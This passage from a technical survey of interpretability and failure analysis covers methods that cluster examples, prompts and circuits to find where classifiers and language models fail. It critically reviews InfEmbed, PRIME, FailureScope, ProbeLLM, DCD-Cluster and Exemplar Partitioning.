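where $x$ is the activation vector that enters the last layer, $y$ has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, and $p$ holds the predicted probabilities. Take two classes, and an image of the first class to which the model gives a probability of only 0.1 for that class. Then $y-p$ is $(0.9,-0.9)$. With another error of the same kind, the first factor is 1.62. With an image of the same class that the model gets right at 0.9, it is 0.18, and with an equally confident error in the opposite direction, it is −1.62. Confident errors of one type therefore attract each other if their activations are similar, without a weight like $\gamma$ to tune.

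On Domino's benchmark, InfEmbed had higher precision than Domino in eight of nine combinations of data type and planted cause. For rare examples in photographs, its precision was 0.65, compared with 0.40 for Domino. On a second benchmark, which uses artificial images with known blind spots, InfEmbed found 91% of the blind spots and Domino found 64%, but InfEmbed also had a higher false discovery rate (0.15 compared with 0.07). Wang and colleagues also report that InfEmbed's slices are more coherent, but this is weak evidence because they measure coherence with the quantity that their k-means step minimises.

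The method can list each slice's "opponents", the training examples that most harm the model's predictions on that slice. For an ImageNet classifier, one slice consisted mostly of vine snakes and analogue clocks. Its strongest opponents came from various classes, but all showed a clock hand, which looks a little like a thin snake.

In another test, Wang and colleagues added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training X-ray from one age group and left the test X-rays unchanged. The worst slice then consisted of test X-rays from that age group, and about 80% of its opponents were training X-rays with the added mark. Since every training X-ray from the age group had the mark, one cannot use the list of opponents to separate the effect of the mark from that of the group. But one would expect training examples of the right class to help, so it is informative that these did harm.

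InfEmbed comes closer to an explanation than Domino does, but it estimates a cause in the training data, not a mechanism in the model. A person still has to work out which feature of the opponents matters. Removing the opponents and retraining would be a direct test. The embedding also uses the true labels, so the low accuracy of some clusters results partly from how they were formed. This is part of a wider problem with using the same labels for clustering and testing.

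### A decision tree inside a group

One can also group the data by a simple rule, without clustering, and train a classifier in each group to separate errors from successes. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) did this with ImageNet in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*. They grouped images either by true label, to study which images of a class the model misses, or by predicted label, to study its false alarms.

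The features come from a second network trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input, because such networks have features that are easier to visualise. For each group, the method keeps the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the first network is wrong. It then fits a decision tree up to three levels deep, where each split divides the images by whether one feature is above or below a threshold. A tree this small is easy to read, and it is meant to describe failures more than to predict them.

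The network misclassified 30.9% of the images labelled "purse". The tree split these images by a feature that appears to respond to buckles. Images with a low value for this feature had an error rate of 41.8% and accounted for 64% of the errors on purses. These figures imply that the low-value images made up about 47% of the purse images and that the error rate on the rest was about 21%. The error rate was therefore about twice as high when the feature was low, but the network still classified most of those images correctly.

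The split is not evidence of two regimes, because the network could apply one mechanism to all purses, adding up evidence from the strap, the shape and the buckle, and fail more often when the buckle is missing. It may also not use the buckle at all, since the feature belongs to the second network, and purses without buckles might be harder for some other reason. Singla and colleagues call their analysis correlational and propose causal tests as future work. Editing the buckle out of a photograph, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag, would be such a test.

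People can usually name these features. In a study with 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft, each participant looked at two groups, one chosen because its features were easy to describe and one chosen at random. All 14 could describe the features of at least one group, and ten could describe those of both. Some of the others had trouble because a feature seemed to stand for two things, such as sky and wires.

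### From a slice to a concept

A person who looks at a slice gives it a name that covers many more examples than the slice contains. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs of dogs in snow and a classifier is wrong on 50 of them. A slice discovery method returns a slice of 60 of these photographs, including all 50 errors. The classifier's accuracy on the slice is 17%, so someone who looks through it will probably conclude that the classifier does badly on dogs in snow. But its accuracy on all 1,000 photographs is 95%. If it is equally accurate on photographs of other dogs, snow doesn't explain the errors.

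The main objection to using slice discovery to learn about a model is that the method selects examples partly because they are errors, so poor accuracy on them doesn't show poor accuracy on the concept they suggest. Domino's benchmark doesn't test for this problem, because the classifier does badly on the planted concepts by design. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) cites a human evaluation of slice discovery, *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson and colleagues, 2023), as evidence that such groups are hard to describe well, and proposes starting with the descriptions instead.

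Their method uses a separate network to tag every image with words such as "grass", "black" or "hanging". Within each class, it tries every combination of up to four tags and calls a combination a failure mode if it meets three conditions:

- Enough images have all the tags, for instance 30.
- The model's accuracy on them is well below its accuracy on the class, for instance by 30 percentage points.
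- Dropping any one of the tags gives a noticeably easier set of images.

The third condition keeps superfluous words out of the description. On a dataset with 17 classes of animals, a search with these settings found 132 failure modes. One was apes that are black, hanging and on a branch. The model's accuracy was 86.2% on apes in general and 41.9% on these.

With about a hundred tags per class, there are roughly four million combinations of up to four, so a few small groups could do badly by chance. Rezaei and colleagues therefore checked the descriptions on images that had played no part in the search. The ape result held up:

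| Tags present | Accuracy on new images of apes |
|---|---|
| black | 73.2% |
| hanging | 70.1% |
| branch | 69.2% |
| black, hanging | 56.3% |
| hanging, branch | 56.3% |
| black, branch | 54.7% |
| black, hanging, branch | 41.2% |

The table also shows how much the wording of a group's description matters. Someone might look at the hardest images and describe them as "black apes", but the model is right on almost three quarters of the images that fit that description.

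Rezaei and colleagues argue that clustering embeddings will often miss such combinations. They found that, in CLIP's embedding space, two photographs of faces with at least five tags in common had a 34% chance of being farther apart than two picked at random. A cluster of nearby images will therefore leave out many that match the description and include others that do not.

Starting from tags answers the objection because the accuracy covers every image that has the tags. However, the tags only describe the images and don't explain the errors. Photographs of black apes hanging from branches may also tend to be dark, or to show the animal from far away, and the tags don't show which of these features affects the model's accuracy. The method is also limited to the tagging network's vocabulary, which makes it less useful in specialised fields such as medical imaging.

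*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) addresses a later step, when someone already has a hypothesis about where a model fails. In its example, a toxic-comment classifier seems to make too many errors on comments about Muslims. A search for the words "Muslim" and "Islam" would miss comments that refer to the group indirectly. The paper's tool, SemSlicer, turns the concept into a yes-or-no question, has a language model answer it for every comment in the dataset, and returns the comments with a "yes". Users can then compute the classifier's accuracy on these comments, which include indirect references if the language model recognised them.

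Yang and colleagues tested this on 26 concepts in four text datasets with known memberships. They measured agreement by the F1 score, which is 100% only if the tool returns every member and nothing else. The best configuration, in which a person helped write the questions, averaged 75.9%. According to the known memberships, accuracy was significantly lower on seven concepts. Using SemSlicer's labels, they identified all seven and wrongly flagged one other. Some of these successes were partly luck. For one of the seven, online discussion comments that mention women, the F1 score was never above 42.5%, so the tool computed the accuracy on a rather different set of comments from the true one.

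### Which models fail which tasks

Most of these methods group examples by their content or by one model's behaviour. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) instead groups tasks by which language models fail them. Saban collected 2,664 tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction-following, with results for 18 models, and kept the 1,253 that at least one frontier model failed.

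Each task has a list of 18 results, one per model, and an embedding of its text. Saban scales both to length one, multiplies the text embedding by $\alpha$ and the results by $1-\alpha$, and joins them. He compresses the joint list to 30 numbers, then applies HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that returns dense regions as clusters and leaves scattered points ungrouped. The following table shows what happens as he increases $\alpha$.

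| $\alpha$ | Clusters | Average silhouette | Clusters with tasks from several benchmarks | Tasks left ungrouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (results only) | 16 | 0.21 | 81.2% | 20.3% |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.12 | 86.7% | 3.0% |
| 0.3 | 14 | 0.28 | 78.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 0.15 | 66.7% | 26.2% |
| 0.7 | 8 | 0.08 | 25.0% | 16.4% |
| 1 (text only) | 15 | 0.09 | 40.0% | 45.2% |

When the text dominates, most clusters stay within one benchmark, so they mainly reflect subject and format. A cluster can contain both general-knowledge questions and programming problems when the results dominate. Saban says he chose $\alpha=0.1$ by silhouette score, although three other values in the table have higher scores. The clear advantage of $\alpha=0.1$ is that it leaves very few tasks ungrouped.

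One group of 278 tasks, more than a fifth of the total, did not separate in the main clustering. A second round, first on the results and then on the text, split it into only two parts.

A silhouette of 0.12 is low, so Saban tested whether it could arise if the models' failures were unrelated. He shuffled each model's results across tasks 1,000 times, which keeps the model's pass rate but breaks any link with the other models' results. The real data scored 0.140 in this run. The shuffled data averaged −0.085, and none of the 1,000 shuffles reached 0.140.

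These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because Saban kept the original cluster labels instead of clustering each shuffled dataset again. Cluster labels fit the data they came from, whether or not the data contain groups. For example, k-means divides four evenly spaced points at 0, 1, 2 and 3 into {0, 1} and {2, 3}, with an average silhouette of 0.47. Shuffling the points while keeping the labels can produce two other divisions, which score −0.08 and −0.25. The original division scores best even though there are no groups. The gap statistic avoids this problem by running the algorithm again on every simulated dataset.

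Twelve of the models also had no results on three of the six benchmarks, and Saban filled each gap with that model's average. All tasks from these three benchmarks therefore share the same twelve values and differ only in their six real results. Some clusters may partly reflect which results were available.

Tests on models left out of the clustering are better evidence that the groups are useful. Saban left out one model at a time, rebuilt the clusters, and tried to rank the left-out model's weaknesses by testing it on a few tasks. With 50 tasks drawn from across the clusters, the estimated and true rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.81, where 1 means the same order. Fifty random tasks gave 0.34, and 50 spread evenly over the benchmarks gave 0.64. But the weaknesses were failure rates in these same clusters, which favours sampling from every cluster. With 100 tasks, spreading them over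 the benchmarks did slightly better than drawing them from across the clusters.

These clusters describe failures but offer little evidence about mechanisms. They come from comparing many models, whereas a regime belongs to one. Two tasks that the same models fail may be equally hard, and 836 of the 1,253 tasks were what Saban calls universal failures. The same applies to his clusters of multi-turn conversations, which have a silhouette of 0.92. He compared only five models there, so pass-or-fail results allow only 32 patterns. The largest cluster contains 162 tasks that all five models failed, and another contains 42 that all five passed. Tasks with identical results will form tight clusters, whatever went wrong in each.

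### Failures and nearby successes

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) generates new questions to find the failures of one language model at a time. Embeddings of prompts tend to group by topic, so a cluster of failed algebra questions may contain sign errors, misread questions and faulty arithmetic. ProbeLLM adds information about the error itself and compares failures with similar questions that the model got right.

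The method first has to collect failures. Starting from questions in an existing benchmark, another language model writes new ones and uses web search and a code interpreter to check the reference answers. It either looks for topics unlike those already covered or makes small changes to an earlier question. To decide which question $v$ to build on next, the search scores each candidate:

$$\hat p(v)+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

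Here $\hat p(v)$ is the share of earlier questions built on $v$ that the model failed, $N(v)$ is the number of those questions, $N(u)$ is the same count for the question $v$ came from, and $\beta$ sets how much to favour candidates with few trials. Suppose $\beta=1$ and $N(u)=12$. A question with six failures in ten trials scores 1.10, and one with one failure in two trials scores 1.61. The search therefore builds on the less explored question, although its failure rate is lower.

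To group the failures, ProbeLLM first has a language model compare each wrong answer with the correct one and write a short description of the error. It then joins this description to the question, embeds the combined text and clusters the embeddings with HDBSCAN. From each cluster, it takes a few failures near the centre and several near the edge, and pairs each edge failure with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. A language model uses this evidence to describe what the failures have in common and the limits of that pattern.

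Huang and colleagues applied ProbeLLM to 12 models, with starting questions from five benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, 35% to 47% of the generated questions led to failures for Grok-4.1-fast, and 56% to 76% did for GPT-4o-mini. These rates measure how well the search finds failures and are a poor measure of everyday reliability, since the search is designed to return to questions that cause trouble. The size of a cluster also depends on where the search concentrated. Huang and colleagues report that the failure modes are broader and more fine-grained than those from fixed benchmarks or earlier automated methods.

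The pairs of failures and successes partly address the objection to slice discovery. If a cluster suggests that the model fails at questions about dates, a question about dates that it answers correctly shows that the description is too broad. But this checks only a few chosen examples and doesn't measure accuracy on the whole concept.

The descriptions are guesses based on the model's outputs. A language model given "42" where the answer is 24 may write that the digits were swapped, even if the model under study arrived at 42 in some other way. The clusters then group failures by how another model interprets them. To test whether a group has a common cause, one could fine-tune the model on some of the group's failures and see whether it improves on the others. When the two questions in a pair differ in only one detail and the model fails just one of them, a researcher can also look for the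 internal values that account for the different results.

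## Grouping language-model inputs by gradients and circuits

ProbeLLM groups a language model's failures by what the model wrote. Other methods group prompts by measurements taken inside the model, which can differ even when the answers are the same. These methods also cover prompts that the model answers correctly.

### Gradients of single predictions

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to group inputs by gradients in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They conjecture that a language model's abilities consist of separate skills, called quanta, that a model either has or lacks, and that larger models have more of them. Retrieving a fact might be one quantum, and continuing a numbered list might be another.

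To find quanta, they cluster a model's predictions. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. For each prediction $i$, one can compute the gradient $g_i$ of the loss with respect to the model's weights. If the model uses the same module for two predictions, the weights in that module should have similar gradients for both, and the weights in irrelevant modules should have gradients near zero. Michaud and colleagues therefore use the angle $\theta_{ij}$ between two gradients as a rough measure of whether the model used similar mechanisms:

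$$\cos\theta_{ij}=\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert},\qquad \text{similarity}=1-\frac{\theta_{ij}}{\pi}$$

The similarity is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0.5 for gradients at right angles and 0 for opposite ones. The method, Quanta Discovery from Gradients, then groups the predictions by spectral clustering, as SpRAy does with heatmaps.

Gradients take a lot of computing power to calculate and compare, so Michaud and colleagues used only the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million weights apart from its embeddings. They chose 10,000 tokens that the model predicted with a probability above about 90% (a loss below 0.1) and divided them into 400 clusters.

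Many but not all of the clusters showed a coherent behaviour. In one, the model continued a numerical sequence, and the correct tokens were various numbers. Most clusters contained predictions of a single token. Michaud and colleagues read through these and judged that the examples in a cluster usually had a common reason for the token. It is hard to be sure of this, because the computation of a gradient starts from the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct token. The gradients for two predictions of the same token therefore have something in common, however the model arrived at them. The cluster of number sequences is better evidence because its tokens differ.

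The method assumes that each prediction relies on only one quantum, which Michaud and colleagues call "likely unrealistic". When they compared Pythia models of increasing size, they found that the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes, which in their theory means that several quanta contribute. If two skills have gradients at right angles and a prediction uses both equally, the prediction's gradient lies at 45° to each, so its similarity to both is 0.75. The algorithm still has to put the prediction in one cluster, and the result won't show that it fit another equally well.

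The theory also predicts cluster sizes. Michaud and colleagues assume that the $k$-th most common quantum helps on a share of tokens proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. Once a model has learned the $n$ most common quanta, the loss it could still remove is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. Among the Pythia models, loss scales as the number of weights raised to the power −0.083. If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, then $\alpha=0.083$, and cluster sizes should fall off with an exponent of about −1.08. Michaud and colleagues measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This was a weak test, because any value between about −0.9 and −1.3 would have agreed with the theory.

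### Responses to perturbed weights

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to the weights. *Structural Inference* and two later papers instead use random changes of a larger size. *Structural Inference* (2025) perturbs the weights of one component at a time, such as an attention head, and favours changes that do little harm to the model's overall loss $L$. It then asks whether a token's own loss $\ell$ rises and falls together with $L$. In simplified form, and up to a constant factor, the token's susceptibility to that component is

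$$\chi=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(L,\;\ell-L\big)$$

Suppose three changes to a head raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If they raise one token's loss by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the susceptibility is negative, which suggests that the head helps the model predict this token. If they lower another token's loss, the susceptibility is positive, and the head probably makes that token less likely.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) computed susceptibilities for the 16 attention heads of a model with three million weights, which represented each token in its context as a point with 16 coordinates. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) clustered tokens by their susceptibilities and found that the same token could fall into different clusters depending on its role. An opening parenthesis was in one cluster when it appeared in a function call such as "f(x)" and in another when it appeared in a list label such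 as "(a)". Different tokens could also share a cluster, as the variable names "h", "u" and "y" did when they appeared in a multiplication.

These examples are a useful addition to the gradient clusters, most of which contained a single token, because they suggest that susceptibilities depend on context as well as the token. But a function call and a list label also differ visibly in the text, so the clusters may reflect a difference in the inputs without a difference in mechanism. And with only one number per head, two computations that depend on the same heads to the same degree look identical.

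### Measuring what a circuit reproduces

With a circuit, a researcher can check directly whether the chosen components are enough to reproduce the model's behaviour. Rai and colleagues measure this by faithfulness:

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the model's raw scores for the right answer and for a wrong one. $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the model with the circuit ablated too. Ablating a component means replacing its activations with those from a counterfactual prompt, such as "27 + 13 =" in place of "10 + 50 =".

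Suppose the full model favours the right answer by 5 points and the ablated model by 1. A circuit that favours it by 4.2 points has a faithfulness of 0.8, and one that favours it by 0.2 points has a faithfulness of −0.2. A circuit can score above 1 if the components left out of it reduce the full model's preference for the right answer. The measure becomes unstable when the full model does barely better than the ablated one, because the denominator is close to zero. Rai and colleagues excluded one such comparison, in which a circuit scored 2.49.

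The circuit from the mix of addition and entity binding scored 0.92 and 0.70 on this measure. Rai and colleagues repeated the experiment with two more tasks. In indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John, the model must name the person who receives something. In sequence completion, the model continues a repeated list. They also added a third model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and left out tasks that a model could not do reliably, which left ten combinations of a model and a pair of tasks. Every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks. When they tested each single-task circuit on the other task in its pair, 13 of the 20 scores were below 0.30.

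A circuit extracted from a mix of prompts can perform well on a task that makes up a minority of them. In GPT-2, the circuit for sequence completion scored −0.47 on indirect object identification (IOI). When IOI prompts made up 30% of the data, the resulting circuit scored 88% as well on IOI as a circuit extracted from IOI prompts alone.

However, the result depends on the attribution method. The experiments above used EAP-IG, which estimates how the output would change if an edge carried its activation from the counterfactual prompt. It multiplies the change in activation by the model's gradient, averaged over several points between the two prompts. With a simpler version that doesn't average, the circuit from the mix of addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on binding. So a circuit extracted from a mixed dataset can miss one of the mechanisms instead of combining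 them.

### Transfer between variants of a task

A researcher can easily avoid mixing addition with entity binding, but may not notice when a model uses more than one mechanism for a single task. To look for such cases, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks. Some were harder, with more numbers to add or more boxes to remember. Some changed the word order or phrasing, and some changed the vocabulary, for example by replacing names with "Person X" and "Person Y".

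They extracted a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and ran transfer tests on 136 pairs of variants that differ in one respect. For variants $i$ and $j$, the shortfall is

$$\Delta_{i\to j}=f(C_j,D_j)-f(C_i,D_j)$$

where $D_j$ is a set of 200 test prompts for variant $j$. It shows how much worse the borrowed circuit does than the variant's own. Small shortfalls can arise by chance, so Rai and colleagues estimated a noise floor for each variant. They repeatedly drew two random samples from the test prompts, with replacement, and recorded how far the same circuit's scores on them differed. The floor is the value that 95% of these differences stayed below, and its median was 0.056. A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds the floors of both variants.

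| Task | Both directions succeed | One succeeds | Neither succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs have interchangeable circuits, though every transfer in sequence completion succeeded. But 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding, because the eight positions a question can ask about yield 28 pairs per model and the seven list lengths yield another 21. The totals are therefore weak evidence of how common multiple mechanisms are across tasks.

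The 86 pairs with success in one direction are hard to interpret. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first box in the list scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the eighth position's own circuit scored 0.93. But the circuit for the eighth position scored 1.22 on questions about the first, while the first position's own circuit scored 0.80. Rai and colleagues leave open whether the model uses one mechanism for both positions and an additional one for the eighth, or two mechanisms that share some parts. A variant's own circuit is also an imperfect standard of comparison, because a borrowed circuit can beat it, which means the extraction procedure does not always find the best circuit of a given size.

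Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs whose circuits failed to transfer in either direction as their strongest evidence for different mechanisms. Four of these pairs come from indirect object identification. Three of the four compare names with letter labels, one in each of the three models. The fourth, in Llama, compares prompts that mention three people with prompts that have a distracting sentence in the middle. The remaining three pairs come from entity binding and all involve the eighth and last position. For entity binding, they cite earlier evidence that models use several interacting mechanisms.

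Two of these seven cases are less secure than the others because one of the shortfalls in each barely exceeds the floor (0.059 compared with 0.053, and 0.064 compared with 0.047). The floor also covers only the choice of test prompts, although the choice of prompts used to extract a circuit matters too. Circuits extracted from two separate halves of the same variant's data have a Jaccard similarity (the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them) of only 0.58. A fairer floor would include the difference in faithfulness between two such circuits.

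The similarity between two circuits' edges is a poor guide to whether the circuits will transfer to each other's prompts. The median similarity was 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transfer one way and 0.45 for pairs that fail both ways. Even the pairs that fail both ways have much in common, since two random sets of edges of the same size have a similarity of 0.026.

### One circuit per cluster

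People chose the variants and may have missed the division that affects how the model processes the prompts. Rai and colleagues therefore propose Data-driven Circuit Discovery, which groups the prompts first and then extracts one circuit for each group. Their implementation, DCD-Cluster, runs k-means on the prompts' compressed attribution scores and applies an ordinary circuit-discovery method to each cluster.

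Before compressing the scores, DCD-Cluster marks the edges that hold 99% of each prompt's total score and discards everything else, including the marked edges' individual scores. Suppose five edges have 60%, 30%, 9.5%, 0.4% and 0.1% of the total on one prompt, and 20%, 70%, 9.2%, 0.5% and 0.3% on another. DCD-Cluster marks the first three edges on both prompts and treats the prompts as identical, although the most important edge differs. It also ignores whether an edge pushed the model towards the right answer or away from it. Rai and colleagues say that skipping this step gives similar results, so the discarded information may not matter much on their data.

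The experiments compare DCD-Cluster with a random partition that has the same number of groups and the same group sizes, to check whether the clusters are meaningful. The first experiments used mixtures of tasks without task labels, with the number of clusters chosen by the gap statistic. DCD-Cluster returned seven clusters for GPT-2, seven for Qwen and eleven for Llama, and every cluster contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2, the circuits from the sequence-completion clusters did well on that task and scored near zero on almost all prompts for indirect object identification. The circuits from the other clusters did the reverse. The random groups contained both tasks, and their circuits worked on both.

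The random groups show that splitting the data does not by itself produce task-specific circuits. But they are an easy baseline to beat here, because sums look nothing like sentences about Mary and John. Clustering the prompts by their words would probably have separated the tasks too, and circuits extracted from those clusters would presumably have been just as specific.

Separating variants of a single task is a harder test. For this test, Rai and colleagues gave both DCD-Cluster and the baseline the true number of variants. They first looked at the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed to transfer in both directions. In indirect object identification, every prompt fell into a cluster made up mostly of its own variant. In entity binding, 87% to 99% of prompts did, compared with an expected 50% for random groups.

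The circuits from these clusters gave less clear results. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits covered different variants. A fifth pair showed a weaker, lopsided pattern. The random groups produced a visible boundary in two of the seven, which shows how easily a few circuits can appear specialised. The difference between four and two is small, and chance alone would produce one at least as large about 30% of the time if the fourteen outcomes were independent.

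On the remaining pairs, DCD-Cluster did not consistently show more structure than the random groups. This is desirable for pairs that transfer in both directions, because there may be no second mechanism to find. It is a bigger problem for pairs that transfer in only one direction, which are the largest category. If those pairs involve partly different mechanisms, DCD-Cluster cannot reliably detect the difference.

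In Llama, DCD-Cluster perfectly separated sums written as "10 + 50 =" from sums written as questions in English, yet the circuit extracted from either kind scored at least 0.90 on the other. The clusters reflected a difference in wording that made little difference to which circuit works. In both Llama and Qwen, however, DCD-Cluster did not separate entity-binding prompts with commas between the items from those with full stops, so the attribution scores do not reproduce every visible difference in the text.

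Rai and colleagues also checked whether the clusters' circuits together cover the test prompts by taking, for each prompt, the highest faithfulness any circuit achieved. This measure favours methods that return many circuits, since the best of seven scores will usually be higher than a single score, even if the seven circuits come from random groups. They use it only to check coverage and say that a high value does not show the grouping is right.

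### Prompt families

DCD-Cluster groups prompts by attribution scores and then extracts circuits. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) first trace a separate circuit for every prompt and then cluster the circuits. The tree of multilingual prompts also comes from their work.

Their tracing method, ACC++, explains why an attention head attends to a particular token. At each position in the text, which they call the destination, a head takes in information from other positions, the sources. It gives each source a score that depends on the activation vectors $x_d$ and $x_s$ at the two positions and on a matrix $W$ that the head learned in training. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into pairs of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ with strengths $\sigma_k$, so that

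$$x_d^\top W x_s=\sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot x_s)$$

Each activation vector is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so one can trace the score back to individual signals. A signal is what one earlier component contributes along one direction.

The head then converts its scores into attention weights that add up to one. A signal that raises the scores of all sources equally doesn't change the weights. ACC++ therefore estimates each signal's contribution to the weight, not to the score. It removes signals one at a time, starting with the largest contributions, until the weight drops below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit.

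The trace starts from the components that directly affect the model's score for the right answer and works backwards through the signals each attention head received. It needs only one run of the model and no counterfactual prompt, so it avoids one weakness of faithfulness scores, which depend on the counterfactual prompts the researcher writes.

Franco and colleagues applied the method to indirect object identification with 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. In one order the recipient comes first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". In the other the giver comes first, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". For each prompt the model answered correctly, they listed the circuit's edges together with the direction each signal used. They defined the distance between two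 lists as one minus their Jaccard similarity, and clustered the prompts by average linkage.

The results differed between the three models they studied:

- In GPT-2, the prompts formed two clearly separate families, one for each order of names.
- In Pythia-160M, which has a similar size and design, they grouped mainly by wording.
- In Gemma-2 2B, a model from Google, neither division was clear, and prompts with the same wording had circuits almost as different as those of any two prompts in the dataset.

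This comparison is good evidence that the clusters reflect something about the models. All three models received the same prompts, so text similarity alone cannot explain why GPT-2's circuits divide by the order of names and Pythia's by wording. Franco and colleagues found weaker clusters when they compared only components or edges, without the directions, so how sharply the circuits separate depends partly on how they are represented.

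Rai and colleagues' clusters provide some independent support. In GPT-2, DCD-Cluster, which traces circuits by a different method, put most prompts with one order of names in one cluster and most with the other order in another. In Qwen and Llama, the two orders shared a cluster. But GPT-2's two families are not fully separate by the transfer test. The circuit for prompts with the giver first scored 0.55 on the other prompts, close to the 0.59 of their own circuit. The other prompts' circuit scored only 0.52 on the giver-first prompts, compared with 0.85 for the giver-first circuit. This is one of the pairs that transfer in one direction, so the two families probably share a substantial part of their mechanism.

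Franco and colleagues represented each family by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the rest of the family. To see what two families share, they compared the signals that reach each attention head in the two representatives. In GPT-2, some heads received nearly the same signals in both families. Sometimes a head in one family received signals much like those reaching a different head in the other, so families can differ in their components without differing in what the model computes.

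The clearest difference was in a head that copies the recipient's name to the end of the prompt. Both families use this head, but its incoming signals point in roughly opposite directions in the two families. When the giver comes first, four earlier heads mark the recipient's name with a feature that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair". Another head adds the same feature at the end of the prompt, and the copying head attends to the name because the two match. When the recipient comes first, the name is not the second item in the pair, and the model relies on more general features of structure and position. A circuit that listed only components would include the copying head for both families and would not show this difference.

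Pythia's families seem to differ less from one another. Franco and colleagues compared the representatives for two wordings, one about people "working at" a place and one about people "commuting to" it. The prompts fell into separate clusters, but much of the mechanism was the same. Most of the strong matches were between the same heads carrying the same kind of signal, attached to different words.

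The account of GPT-2's two families also depends on descriptions of the signals, which a language model wrote after reading passages where each signal was strong. Franco and colleagues then tested whether a language model could use each description to tell such passages from random ones. The median accuracy was 70% for GPT-2, 65% for Pythia and 60% for Gemma. The descriptions applied significantly more often to the strong passages than to the random ones for 63% of the signals in GPT-2, but only 31% in Gemma. Franco and colleagues add that their procedure favours signals that draw attention directly to a token, and may miss signals that work by reducing attention to other tokens. A phrase such as "second item in a parallel pair" is therefore a reasonable guess about what the head responds to. One could test it by removing that signal and checking whether GPT-2 still names the recipient when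 the giver comes first.

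## Fitting a separate classifier in each region of activation space

A model computes its activations every time it runs, so grouping inputs by their activations takes less work than clustering circuits, which researchers must first trace. They can then divide activation space into regions and fit a small classifier to the inputs in each. If these classifiers do better than a single one fitted to all the inputs, their weights may describe what the model does in each region. However, they may also do better only because the regions are small enough for a linear function to fit.

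### Exemplar Partitioning

Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposes a way to find regions in one pass through the data. A language model's activations share a large common component, so they all point in roughly the same direction. The method first subtracts a fixed centre $\mu$ from each activation $a$ and scales the result to length one:

$$\phi(a)=\frac{a-\mu}{\lVert a-\mu\rVert}$$

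The first activation becomes an exemplar, the fixed representative of a region. Each later activation joins the region of the nearest exemplar if its cosine distance to that exemplar is within a threshold $\theta$, and otherwise becomes a new exemplar. This is an old algorithm called leader clustering. The method processes the data in batches and stops when a batch of 16,384 activations produces no new exemplar.

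The analyst sets $\theta$ as a percentile of the distances between sampled pairs of activations. At the first percentile, about 1% of pairs are closer together than $\theta$. For layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, the tenth percentile gives 203 regions and the first gives 20,295, so the analyst still controls the number of regions, though indirectly.

Unlike k-means, Exemplar Partitioning represents each region by a real activation, because a running average moves as the region grows. Suppose the distance threshold is 12 and four points on a line arrive in the order 0, 10, 16, 20. After two points the average is 5, so 16 is close enough to join. That moves the average to 8.7, which is close enough for 20 to join. With a fixed exemplar at 0, the point at 16 is too far away and starts a second region, which 20 then joins. Rumbelow found that running averages often drifted towards the overall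 mean and produced huge regions that contained most of the data. An average may also be a vector that the model never produces. Because each exemplar comes from a known prompt, one can also look up where the same prompt falls in another layer or another model.

However, the regions depend on the order of the data. If 10 arrives first in the example, there is only one region, because all four points are within 12 of it. Rumbelow built partitions from five different orderings and matched their regions. The regions that reproduced best had many members pointing in similar directions. Matched regions had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.83 in the top fifth by a score that combines these two properties, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 in the bottom fifth. An analyst can compute the score from a single partition and set the unstable regions aside.

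Rumbelow tested whether the regions are meaningful using AxBench, a benchmark with 500 concepts such as "biographical information about a person". For each concept, Rumbelow picked the region that best separates 72 texts with the concept from 72 without it, then tested that region on 72 new texts. The score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. A region can be represented by either its exemplar or the average of its members, both of which the method stores.

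| Percentile | Regions | Score with averages | Score with exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18,674 | 0.930 | 0.914 |
| 1 | 5,796 | 0.937 | 0.832 |
| 2 | 2,037 | 0.915 | 0.842 |
| 4 | 686 | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| 8 | 226 | 0.889 | 0.866 |

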